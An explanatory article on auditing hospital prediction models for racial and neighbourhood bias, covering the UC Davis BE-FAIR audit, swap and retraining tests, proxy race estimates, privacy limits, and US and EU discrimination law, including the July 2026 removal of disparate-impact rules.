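The University of California, Davis, has published one of the more detailed audits of a model in use. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more and contact those they think would benefit. BE-FAIR, the team's nine-step procedure for building and checking such models, also includes consulting patients and training staff.

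The team compared predicted events with actual events for 114,311 patients, by race and by the Healthy Places Index, a Californian measure on which a lower score means worse living conditions. The table gives the results for hospital stays, with patients divided into quarters by neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Patients hospitalised | Hospitalised patients whom the model had flagged | Flagged patients who were hospitalised |
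|---|---|---|---|
| Least healthy quarter | 6.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Second quarter | 4.7% | 39% | 21% |
| Third quarter | 3.8% | 33% | 19% |
| Healthiest quarter | 3.0% | 27% | 18% |

By one measure, the model favoured poor neighbourhoods, missing 54% of the patients from the least healthy quarter who went into hospital but 73% of those from the healthiest. However, a patient from a poor neighbourhood had to be at greater real risk to reach a score of 60. At the same predicted risk, the odds of a hospital stay were roughly 19% higher in the least healthy quarter than in the healthiest, and roughly 14% higher for Black patients than for white ones.

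Both results can hold because poor neighbourhoods have more high-risk patients. The model flagged about 12% of patients in the least healthy quarter and 4.5% in the healthiest, but the gap would have been larger if it had treated patients at equal risk equally. A hospital that checked only missed cases would not have noticed this.

The model's predictions were too high for everyone because the developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an event. They were closest to the truth for some of the groups that the paper describes as underpredicted. When resources are limited, the important measure is how much each group's risk is overstated compared with the others', as with the Framingham score in Scotland.

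UC Davis kept the cutoff at 60, partly because its staff could contact only so many patients, and changed its outreach instead. For example, staff called patients at different times of the month because some had said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone. The published results cover the model's predictions, not whether more patients from poor neighbourhoods enrolled or stayed out of hospital.

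The audit also left out 31,470 patients (21.6%) whose records lacked a risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood index. Gupta and colleagues found no substantive differences between patients with and without missing values. But the index was missing when the hospital had no address on file, so an audit by neighbourhood can't include people with no recorded home.

Incomplete records can also make the model itself worse. Juhn and colleagues (2022) tested models for childhood asthma and compared errors by HOUSES, an index based on the family's own housing. They used the balanced error rate, which averages the share of children with the outcome whom the model missed and the share of children without it whom the model flagged. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, the rate for the poorest quarter was 1.35 times the rate for the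 others. For example, if the rate were 20% for the others, it would be 27% for the poorest quarter.

Records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones. Chin describes how this can happen in Chicago, where a poor patient might go to the university's hospital for one admission and the county hospital for the next, leaving each with only part of the history. A child who has had four asthma attacks, two of them recorded elsewhere, appears to have had two. Adding a deprivation score to the model might raise such a child's predicted risk, but it would not add the missing attacks to the record.

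Other audits have found different patterns. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models that predict childhood obesity performed slightly better for Black patients and Medicaid patients than for patients overall. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that several scores were more likely to miss white and higher-income patients who returned to hospital, and to wrongly flag Black and low-income patients. Whether these errors disadvantage the missed patients or the wrongly flagged ones depends on whether a flag brings help or a penalty.

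The gaps an audit finds also depend on which deprivation measure it uses. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* evaluated dementia models using both the Area Deprivation Index and HOUSES. The models had higher error rates for poorer patients in nearly every comparison, but the gaps differed between the two measures, and HOUSES showed finer variation.

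When a comparison reveals a gap, the obvious corrections have drawbacks. A hospital could lower the cutoff for the group whose cases it misses, but Rajkomar and colleagues warn that staff may learn to ignore that group's alerts because of the extra false alarms. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* tested three correction methods. Without correction, the models missed Black patients 22% less often than white patients in one type of heart failure, and missed Hispanic patients 22% more often than white patients in another. All three methods narrowed the gaps but slightly reduced ranking accuracy.

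### Removing the location, then swapping it

Comparing groups can reveal a gap but not whether location caused it. To test that, an auditor can retrain the model on the same patients without any data derived from their addresses, including distances and deprivation scores, and compare the two versions' predictions for each patient.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, tested the effect of race rather than location. They trained two neural networks on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, one with the patient's race and one without. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without, so race would have appeared to make no difference in a test of overall accuracy. But the predicted chance of admission changed by several percentage points for some groups.

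| Average change when the model receives race, in percentage points | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | +1.9 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| Groups made equal in size | +3.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Equal groups, race labels shuffled | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Neural networks trained repeatedly on the same data can give different predictions each time. The researchers therefore started both versions from the same values where they could and repeated the training 50 times. An auditor who trained each version only once could mistake this random variation for an effect of location.

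Retraining can't show whether the model is better with or without race. Doctors had admitted 43% of the white patients, 29% of the Black patients and 25% of the Hispanic patients, so adding race moved the predictions closer to those decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the doctors had admitted the right patients.

Retraining also can't remove what the other inputs reveal, as the remaining gap at Samorani's clinic suggests. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues report in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

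The swap test changes only the patient's location and keeps the trained model fixed. Suppose Ellen Marsh's clinic double-books anyone whose predicted risk of missing an appointment is above 25%. She lives in a ZIP code with a coefficient of 0 and has a predicted risk of 20%. If the auditor changes her ZIP code in the test data to one with a coefficient of 0.4, her odds rise by half and her risk becomes 27%. The clinic would now double-book her, even though her age and attendance are the same.

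This measures how much the finished model relies on location, which retraining without location may not reveal. If past missed visits carry much the same information as ZIP codes, a model retrained without ZIP codes will use missed visits instead, and its predictions will hardly change. The original model may still make very different predictions for two patients whose records differ only in ZIP code.

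The auditor has to change every input that depends on the address. If Marsh's ZIP code moves across the city but her distance to the clinic stays at half a mile, the inputs describe a patient who can't exist, and the auditor can learn little from the prediction. The test also holds her past attendance fixed, although someone who had always lived near a train line might have missed fewer visits. A large change in the prediction isn't always a fault, because a model that predicts the risk of lead poisoning should give a different result when a child's home changes.

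Shuffling the labels is a useful check on the swap. When Licoppe's team gave patients random race labels, the shifts almost vanished (last row of the table), so the shifts had come from the link between patients and their labels. An auditor could shuffle ZIP codes in the same way. For a language model, Zhang's results suggest also testing a version with no neighbourhood description, because merely mentioning a topic can change the rating.

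### After staff start using the model

A model that passes every test on old records can still lead to unequal care. Rajkomar and colleagues describe how staff may trust a score too much for patients for whom it works poorly, or ignore alerts that are often wrong for one group. The hospital therefore has to record whom the model flagged, whom staff contacted, who accepted help and what happened next, again by race and by neighbourhood. Otherwise, it could flag enough patients from a poor district but not notice that few of them answered the phone.

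A model's accuracy is harder to judge when the care it prompts works. Suppose nurses call 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, and their calls prevent 100 of the 300 expected admissions. The records will show an admission rate of 20%, so the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. A new model trained on those records would predict a lower risk for such patients and might drop them from the call list. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a similar loop in which staff follow a wrong recommendation, and their agreement becomes training data for the next model.

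A comparison group would separate the two explanations. If a hospital has too few nurses to call every patient near the cutoff, it could choose at random which of them to call, then compare admissions between those it called and those it didn't. This would measure the benefit of a call in poor and rich neighbourhoods, though detecting small differences would take many patients.

Such tests are scarce. Of the 17 studies in the 2026 scoping review that reported Juhn's figures, only one tested an intervention, a programme that offered financial help to cancer patients. The earlier steps are often missing too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* found that four readmission models available for more than a decade had undergone little or no evaluation for bias. Only eight of the 121 studies reviewed in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* fully reported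 on equity, and one of those compared results by the income and racial make-up of patients' neighbourhoods. Interviews for *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) suggest that even teaching hospitals, which have more researchers than most, give equity limited attention when they set rules for AI.

### When the auditor has to estimate race

Hospitals that don't know their patients' race often estimate it from surname and address. In March 2026, Xin, Hooker and Huang showed in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that such estimates can mislead an audit even when most of them are right. The audits they studied use regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between racial groups after allowing for other factors.

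Part of the distortion comes from mixing. If some patients have the wrong label, each labelled group contains members of the other, and the averages move closer together. With two groups and random errors,

measured gap = true gap × (share of the "Black" group who are Black − share of the "other" group who are Black)

Suppose Black patients wait 26 minutes on average and others wait 20. If 80% of the patients labelled Black and 5% of those labelled other are actually Black, the audit will measure a gap of 6 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 4.5 minutes, a quarter less than the true gap of 6 minutes.

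The errors aren't random, however, because the estimates depend partly on the address. A Black patient is more likely to be mislabeled in a mostly white district than in a mostly Black one. Suppose a clinic has 100 Black patients in a segregated, poor district who wait 30 minutes, 100 in mixed districts who wait 22, and 800 other patients who wait 20. The true gap is still 6 minutes. If the method labels only the first 100 as Black, the audit will compare their 30 minutes with an average of 20.2 for everyone else and find a gap of 9.8 minutes.

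So an audit that uses estimated race can understate or exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues confirmed this using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, linked by ZIP code to car insurance premiums. The errors in estimated race varied with the ZIP code's racial make-up and wealth, and remained related to premiums after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Earlier mortgage studies had also found errors in both directions.

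The data come from insurance, but the mixing results from the arithmetic, so it would affect a hospital's audit in the same way. It is especially awkward for models that use location, because the address influences both the score and the estimate of race. The auditor could then mistake a difference between districts for a difference between races, or the reverse.

Asking a sample of patients for their race would let the hospital measure how often the estimates are wrong, and where. Xin and colleagues also describe methods that give a range of possible gaps instead of a single figure, and one that uses surnames to correct the estimate. The correction assumes that a surname has no connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. An auditor can't fully verify this, so a range is easier to defend, though less satisfying to report.

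### Audits need the data that privacy rules restrict

Better audits require patients' self-reported race and a location precise enough to assign a deprivation score, but privacy safeguards tend to remove or blur both. This is less of a problem inside the hospital, where HIPAA lets authorised staff use addresses for this kind of work. Outside auditors are more limited because a Safe Harbor file has too little local detail to compare neighbourhoods, and the five-digit ZIP codes in a limited data set are too coarse for the Area Deprivation Index.

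The hospital could assign the deprivation scores and tell the auditor only which fifth of neighbourhoods, ranked by deprivation, each patient lives in, along with the patient's race, predicted risk and outcome. The auditor could then compare calibration and missed cases, but could not swap patients' locations or discover that the index had wrongly ranked a poor district as comfortable. Those checks require the model and the detailed location data, so the auditor would have to work in a secure environment at the hospital or ask its staff to run them.

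Small groups are hard to audit without risking patients' privacy, and better security doesn't solve this. UC Davis had 415 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of whom eight had an emergency visit. The model flagged six of the eight (75%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Such an imprecise figure is of little use for judging the model, and publishing it could reveal something about a patient to a neighbour. Withholding it protects the patients but leaves the group unaudited. Several hospitals could combine their results, but they would have to agree on how to share them.

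A hospital that removes location from its model still has to keep addresses for its audits, although it can store them separately and limit who sees them. Those limits may not reassure patients who know that immigration authorities have obtained addresses and ethnicities from Medicaid. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that patients who distrust a model may withhold information or avoid the hospital. An audit that drops incomplete records, as the one at UC Davis did, would leave out patients who withhold their race or address.

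## What discrimination law requires of location-based tools

A hospital may learn from an audit that its readmission model assigns too few nurse calls to Black patients. Whether the hospital has broken the law depends on which law applies, and in the United States the answer became less certain in July 2026.

The main federal law is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do through Medicare or Medicaid. Its ban on race discrimination is based on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers all federally funded programmes. Neither law lists income, so they don't prohibit a model that disadvantages poor white patients because they are poor.

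### The rule on decision support tools

The health department's regulation under section 1557, reproduced in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), deals with predictive tools in 45 CFR 92.210. It has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) forbids a hospital to discriminate on any of the listed grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- Paragraph (b) gives the hospital an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs "measure" race or another listed characteristic.
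- Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under (b).

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. The hospital must comply with all three, even if it bought the tool from a software company.

The definition of a tool includes paper scorecards as well as neural networks, but only if they support clinical decisions. A score that determines which discharged patients a nurse calls probably qualifies. Software that only schedules appointments doesn't. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to that software, because the regulation counts "all of the operations" of a hospital or clinic as a health programme.

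The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". The department wrote in 2024 that it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools, so a teaching hospital with its own data scientists should expect to do more than a rural clinic.

### Whether a ZIP code measures race

A ZIP code can reveal a lot about a patient's race, but it doesn't measure race directly. In the preamble to the rule (Federal Register, 2024), the department said that hospitals need not identify every tool that uses an indirect measure of race or age, because so many inputs are indirect measures. But it said hospitals "should exercise caution" with tools known to use such measures, since these could still lead to illegal discrimination, and added that section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination in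 general. A hospital therefore has no duty to search for tools that use ZIP codes, but it can still break the law by using one.

Some location-based variables come closer to measuring race. The Social Vulnerability Index and the segregation index that Foryciarz and colleagues proposed both include residents' race, but they describe the area rather than the patient, and the regulation leaves their status unclear. An estimate of a patient's race from surname and address is harder to defend as an indirect measure, because its purpose is to estimate race.

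The distinction may matter less in practice than it seems, because most clinical models use the patient's age or sex, and either input brings the model under paragraph (b). Paragraph (c) then requires the hospital to reduce "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", and its wording isn't limited to the characteristic that triggered the duty. On this reading, a hospital whose model uses age and ZIP code has to consider racial bias too. A hospital could argue for a narrower reading that covers only age.

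Many commenters on the draft rule objected that hospitals buy most of their tools and can't see how they work. The department replied that hospitals need not obtain a developer's training data. But if a hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, it should consult public sources or ask the developer. The department listed medical journals, news reports of reliable studies and professional associations as places where a hospital might learn of a problem. A large hospital would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known, because researchers have published so much on ZIP codes and race.

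### The change of July 2026

For more than sixty years, federal rules under Title VI covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, barring recipients of federal funds from using criteria that had a discriminatory effect. The health department's predecessor wrote the first of these rules in December 1964, five months after Congress passed the law, and the Department of Justice wrote its own in 1966 (Department of Justice, 2025). The health department's version also applied this test to choosing sites for facilities (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), so it could have covered a model that helped a hospital decide where to open a clinic.

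In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under the effects test, so only the government could enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI rules that December, and the health department did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect.

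LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department (HHS) removed the ban on criteria with a discriminatory effect, a duty to correct the effects of one's own past discrimination, and a permission to consider race when trying to reach groups that a programme served poorly. The department did not set out to remove the ban on denying someone a service because of race, which appears in eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited* and concerns intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, "along with other evidence", when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

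The department's two main reasons were that, in its view, the effects test went beyond what Congress had prohibited and encouraged hospitals to balance their decisions by race to avoid an investigation. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said the department would not press doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

The Justice Department had made the same case at greater length. Title VI lets agencies write rules to "effectuate" its ban on discrimination. The Supreme Court has held that the ban covers only intentional discrimination, so the Justice Department argued that a rule against unintended effects forbids conduct that the law allows. It also argued that an organisation can't check for such effects without studying race, and may then treat people differently by race to even out the outcomes, which the Constitution restricts. It also cited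 the cost of such studies and of lawsuits.

Rosenbaum (2026), an emerita professor of health law, replied to the Justice Department that January, accusing it of misrepresenting the law. Title VI forbids "discrimination" and doesn't mention intent. The officials who wrote the first rules, soon after Congress passed Title VI, took the word to cover both intentional and unintentional discrimination. Rosenbaum argues that they had good reason to, because the design of a programme like Medicaid can exclude people even if nobody intends it. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program adds that the effects test let people challenge harms such as disproportionate financial burdens without proving intent.

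Rosenbaum is right about the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court has read them as the Justice Department says. In *Sandoval* the Court treated it as beyond dispute that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It did not decide whether an agency may enforce that ban by forbidding harmful effects as well. It assumed for the sake of argument that an agency may, but noted "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions.

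The constitutional argument is weaker when a hospital uses a model to make decisions. The hospital must compare results by race to find a disparity, but it can often correct the disparity by choosing a more suitable outcome for the model to predict or by removing a misleading input. Neither change requires it to treat any patient differently because of race.

The health department issued its new rule without asking for public comment, and the rule may not last. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, expect legal challenges to the Education Department's matching rule for colleges, particularly because that department didn't ask for public comment either.

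### One model under both standards

A hypothetical hospital serves two districts of 1,000 patients each, one 90% Black and the other 10% Black. In each district, 200 patients need a call from a nurse after discharge. The hospital uses a model to predict this need from age, past visits and ZIP code, but not race. Patients in the mostly Black district find it harder to get to the hospital, so they have fewer recorded visits, and the model underestimates their need.

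| | Patients | Need a call | Flagged for a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black district | 1,000 | 200 | 60 |
| Other district | 1,000 | 200 | 140 |
| All Black patients | 1,000 | 200 | 68 |
| All other patients | 1,000 | 200 | 132 |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that, within a district, need and flags are unrelated to race. Under that assumption, Black patients get about half as many calls as other patients with the same needs, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

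Under the effects standard, an investigator would first have to show that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one racial group, and the table is enough to show this. The hospital could then offer a legitimate reason for using the model, such as having too few nurses to call everyone. The investigator would next ask whether another method would serve that purpose with less harm. If the hospital could retrain the model on an outcome that depends less on access to care and flag 100 patients in each district, it would probably lose, regardless of its motives.

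Under the intent standard, the same table is only initial evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that a decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Investigators would look for evidence of intent in emails, departures from the hospital's usual procedure, or a history of similar decisions. Adding ZIP codes to keep Black patients off the call list would break the law under either standard. If the developers had added ZIP codes because doing so improved the AUC, and nobody had looked at race, the hospital very probably would not have violated Title VI.

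The hardest case is a hospital that audits its model, finds the gap and keeps using the model because a new one would cost too much. The hospital would probably fail the effects test. Under the intent test, knowing about the harm isn't enough by itself, but it could support a claim if other evidence also suggested intent.

This gives hospitals a reason not to audit their tools, since the results can only add to the evidence against them. Paragraphs (b) and (c) of 92.210 still give them a reason to do so, as did the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that this advice is hard to reconcile with the rule the Justice Department issued five months later.

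The intent standard also affects how a hospital may correct the gap. Retraining the model on a better outcome should be safe, because it treats nobody differently by race. Reserving calls for Black patients would be intentional discrimination in the government's view. Making extra calls to the mostly Black district carries a legal risk between those two. Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, written for universities, warns that the Justice Department would probably treat a neutral criterion as unlawful if someone chose it to increase a particular racial group's participation. The July 2025 guidance applies the same reasoning to organisations that target places for their racial make-up.

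Two hospitals could therefore add the same deprivation score to the same model and be in different legal positions, depending on their reasons. A hospital that added it because patients from poor areas return to hospital more often would have a good defence, while one that said it wanted to reach more Black patients could face a complaint. A hospital has good reason to record its clinical reasons for using location before it starts doing so. The scheduling method that nearly closed the racial gap in waiting times at Samorani's clinic is even riskier legally, because it uses each patient's race.

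### What remains open under section 1557

The July 2026 rule changed the Title VI regulations but not 92.210. In June, HHS (2026) had confirmed that it would keep enforcing the race protections in its section 1557 regulation, after a federal court struck down only the gender identity provisions. But neither action settles whether 92.210(a), which forbids a hospital to "discriminate" through a tool, covers unintended effects on racial groups.

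Section 1557 forbids discrimination on the grounds listed in Title VI and uses Title VI's enforcement procedures. A hospital could therefore argue that a race claim under section 1557 must meet Title VI's standard, which requires proof of intent. A federal court in Pennsylvania took roughly this view in *SEPTA v. Gilead Sciences* (2015). In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services*, decided the same year, a court in Minnesota thought Congress had more likely meant a single standard for every kind of discrimination that section 1557 covers. Rosenbaum goes further and calls disparate impact a core feature of the law.

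The regulation's wording supports arguments on both sides of whether 92.210 covers unintentional discrimination. A hospital could argue that the department deliberately left "has the effect of" out of 92.210, since it used the phrase in a provision on sex discrimination. A patient could answer that paragraph (c) requires hospitals to reduce a "risk" of discrimination from tools, which would be an odd way to describe intentional discrimination. The preamble's warning about indirect measures also makes more sense if effects count.

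The Supreme Court dismissed *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe* before deciding whether section 1557 allows disparate-impact claims (CHLPI, 2025). People with HIV had challenged an insurance plan that required them to get their medicines by mail, which they said deprived them of contact with a pharmacist and put their privacy at risk. Because the case concerned disability, even a ruling might not have settled the question for race.

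Judges will largely have to decide for themselves what Section 1557 requires of location-based tools. O'Neill Institute's *Legal Challenges Against ACA's Section 1557 Anti-Discrimination Protections* explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A court could therefore reject the broad view in the preamble to the 2024 rule or a narrow view from the present administration. The Department of Health and Human Services chooses which complaints to pursue, and a race discrimination complaint based only on effects probably has little chance.

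### What software developers must disclose

A hospital can't identify the tools that use race if it doesn't know their inputs. A separate federal rule from January 2024 was meant to help. It requires companies with federally certified health record software to give users a description of any predictive tool they supply with it. This description, known as the tool's source attributes, covers whether the tool uses race, ethnicity or certain social data as inputs, and how the developer tested it for fairness. The company must also publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks.

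The health department expected this rule to complement 92.210, since hospitals could read the description instead of questioning each developer. But the rule doesn't cover a tool that the hospital built itself or bought separately from another company. Hospitals could also miss a tool's use of ZIP codes, because the required list focuses on race and other named characteristics and on social data recorded in standard forms.

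Patients have fewer rights to this information. Many who commented on 92.210 wanted hospitals to tell patients which algorithms they used, because patients otherwise couldn't know that a tool had discriminated against them. The department refused to require this, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools, though it called disclosure good practice. If staff note in Ellen Marsh's record that they used a tool, she can find out by requesting a copy of the record under HIPAA.

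The developers' duty may be short-lived. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation of record software. A hospital that relies on these descriptions would be wise to require the same facts in its purchase contracts and ask specifically about ZIP codes, distances and deprivation scores.

### State law

The federal change doesn't remove the effects test from state law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that organisations' state and local obligations continue. Schmidt's *State Law Alternatives for Medicaid Enforcement* (2026) presents state discrimination claims as a way for low-income people to enforce their access to care.

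In Marsh's state, the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government bodies from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race. Its wording is close to the wording the federal government has now deleted. The act also lets people sue, which *Sandoval* had stopped them from doing under the federal rules. If Cook County's public hospital used the model in the table, its Black patients might have a claim under this act, but patients of a private hospital would not.

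Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers that use AI in hiring, promotion or similar decisions to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The rule protects a hospital's staff but not its patients. It does show that lawmakers can restrict a specific input by name and avoid arguing over whether it "measures" race.

Other states cover more of health care. California applies an effects test to programmes that receive state money, and it also bars health insurers from using AI that discriminates "directly or indirectly" when they review whether care is necessary. New Jersey's discrimination law covers hospitals, and in December 2025 the state adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that also cover automated decision tools.

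A December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order could threaten some of the newer laws, but the older ones in Illinois and California apply to any criterion, whether or not a computer is involved.

### European law

Under European Union law, a practice can still be discriminatory because of its effects, without proof of intent. The Racial Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, covers public and private health care. It defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

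The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a location-based practice in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters on poles six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about eye level in other districts. The company said people in the Roma district had tampered with their meters. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could be indirect discrimination otherwise. The shopkeeper who brought the case was not Roma, but the Court allowed her to rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

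A European hospital using the model in the table would therefore have to justify it. Calling high-risk patients is a legitimate aim, but the hospital would struggle to show that the model was necessary if a retrained version worked as well and flagged both districts equally. After *CHEZ*, white patients in the mostly Black district might also have a claim.

Proving the disadvantage would be much harder than in the United States. Many European hospitals don't record patients' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data, so a patient may be unable to produce the last two rows of the table. The directive also doesn't cover income. France partly filled this gap in 2014 by making place of residence a protected characteristic. French law still permits measures that favour residents of particular areas to promote equal treatment, so using location to offer help would be legally safer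 for a hospital than using it to withhold help.

The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply before anyone is harmed. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they sort emergency patients by urgency, if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential health services, or if they are part of medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct these biases, which would ease the problem of missing records. A model that only predicts missed appointments may not fit any of the high-risk categories.

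An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as emergency triage now start on 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices on 2 August 2028. Until then, a patient in Europe who suspects that a model disadvantages their district has to rely mainly on the older discrimination and privacy laws.
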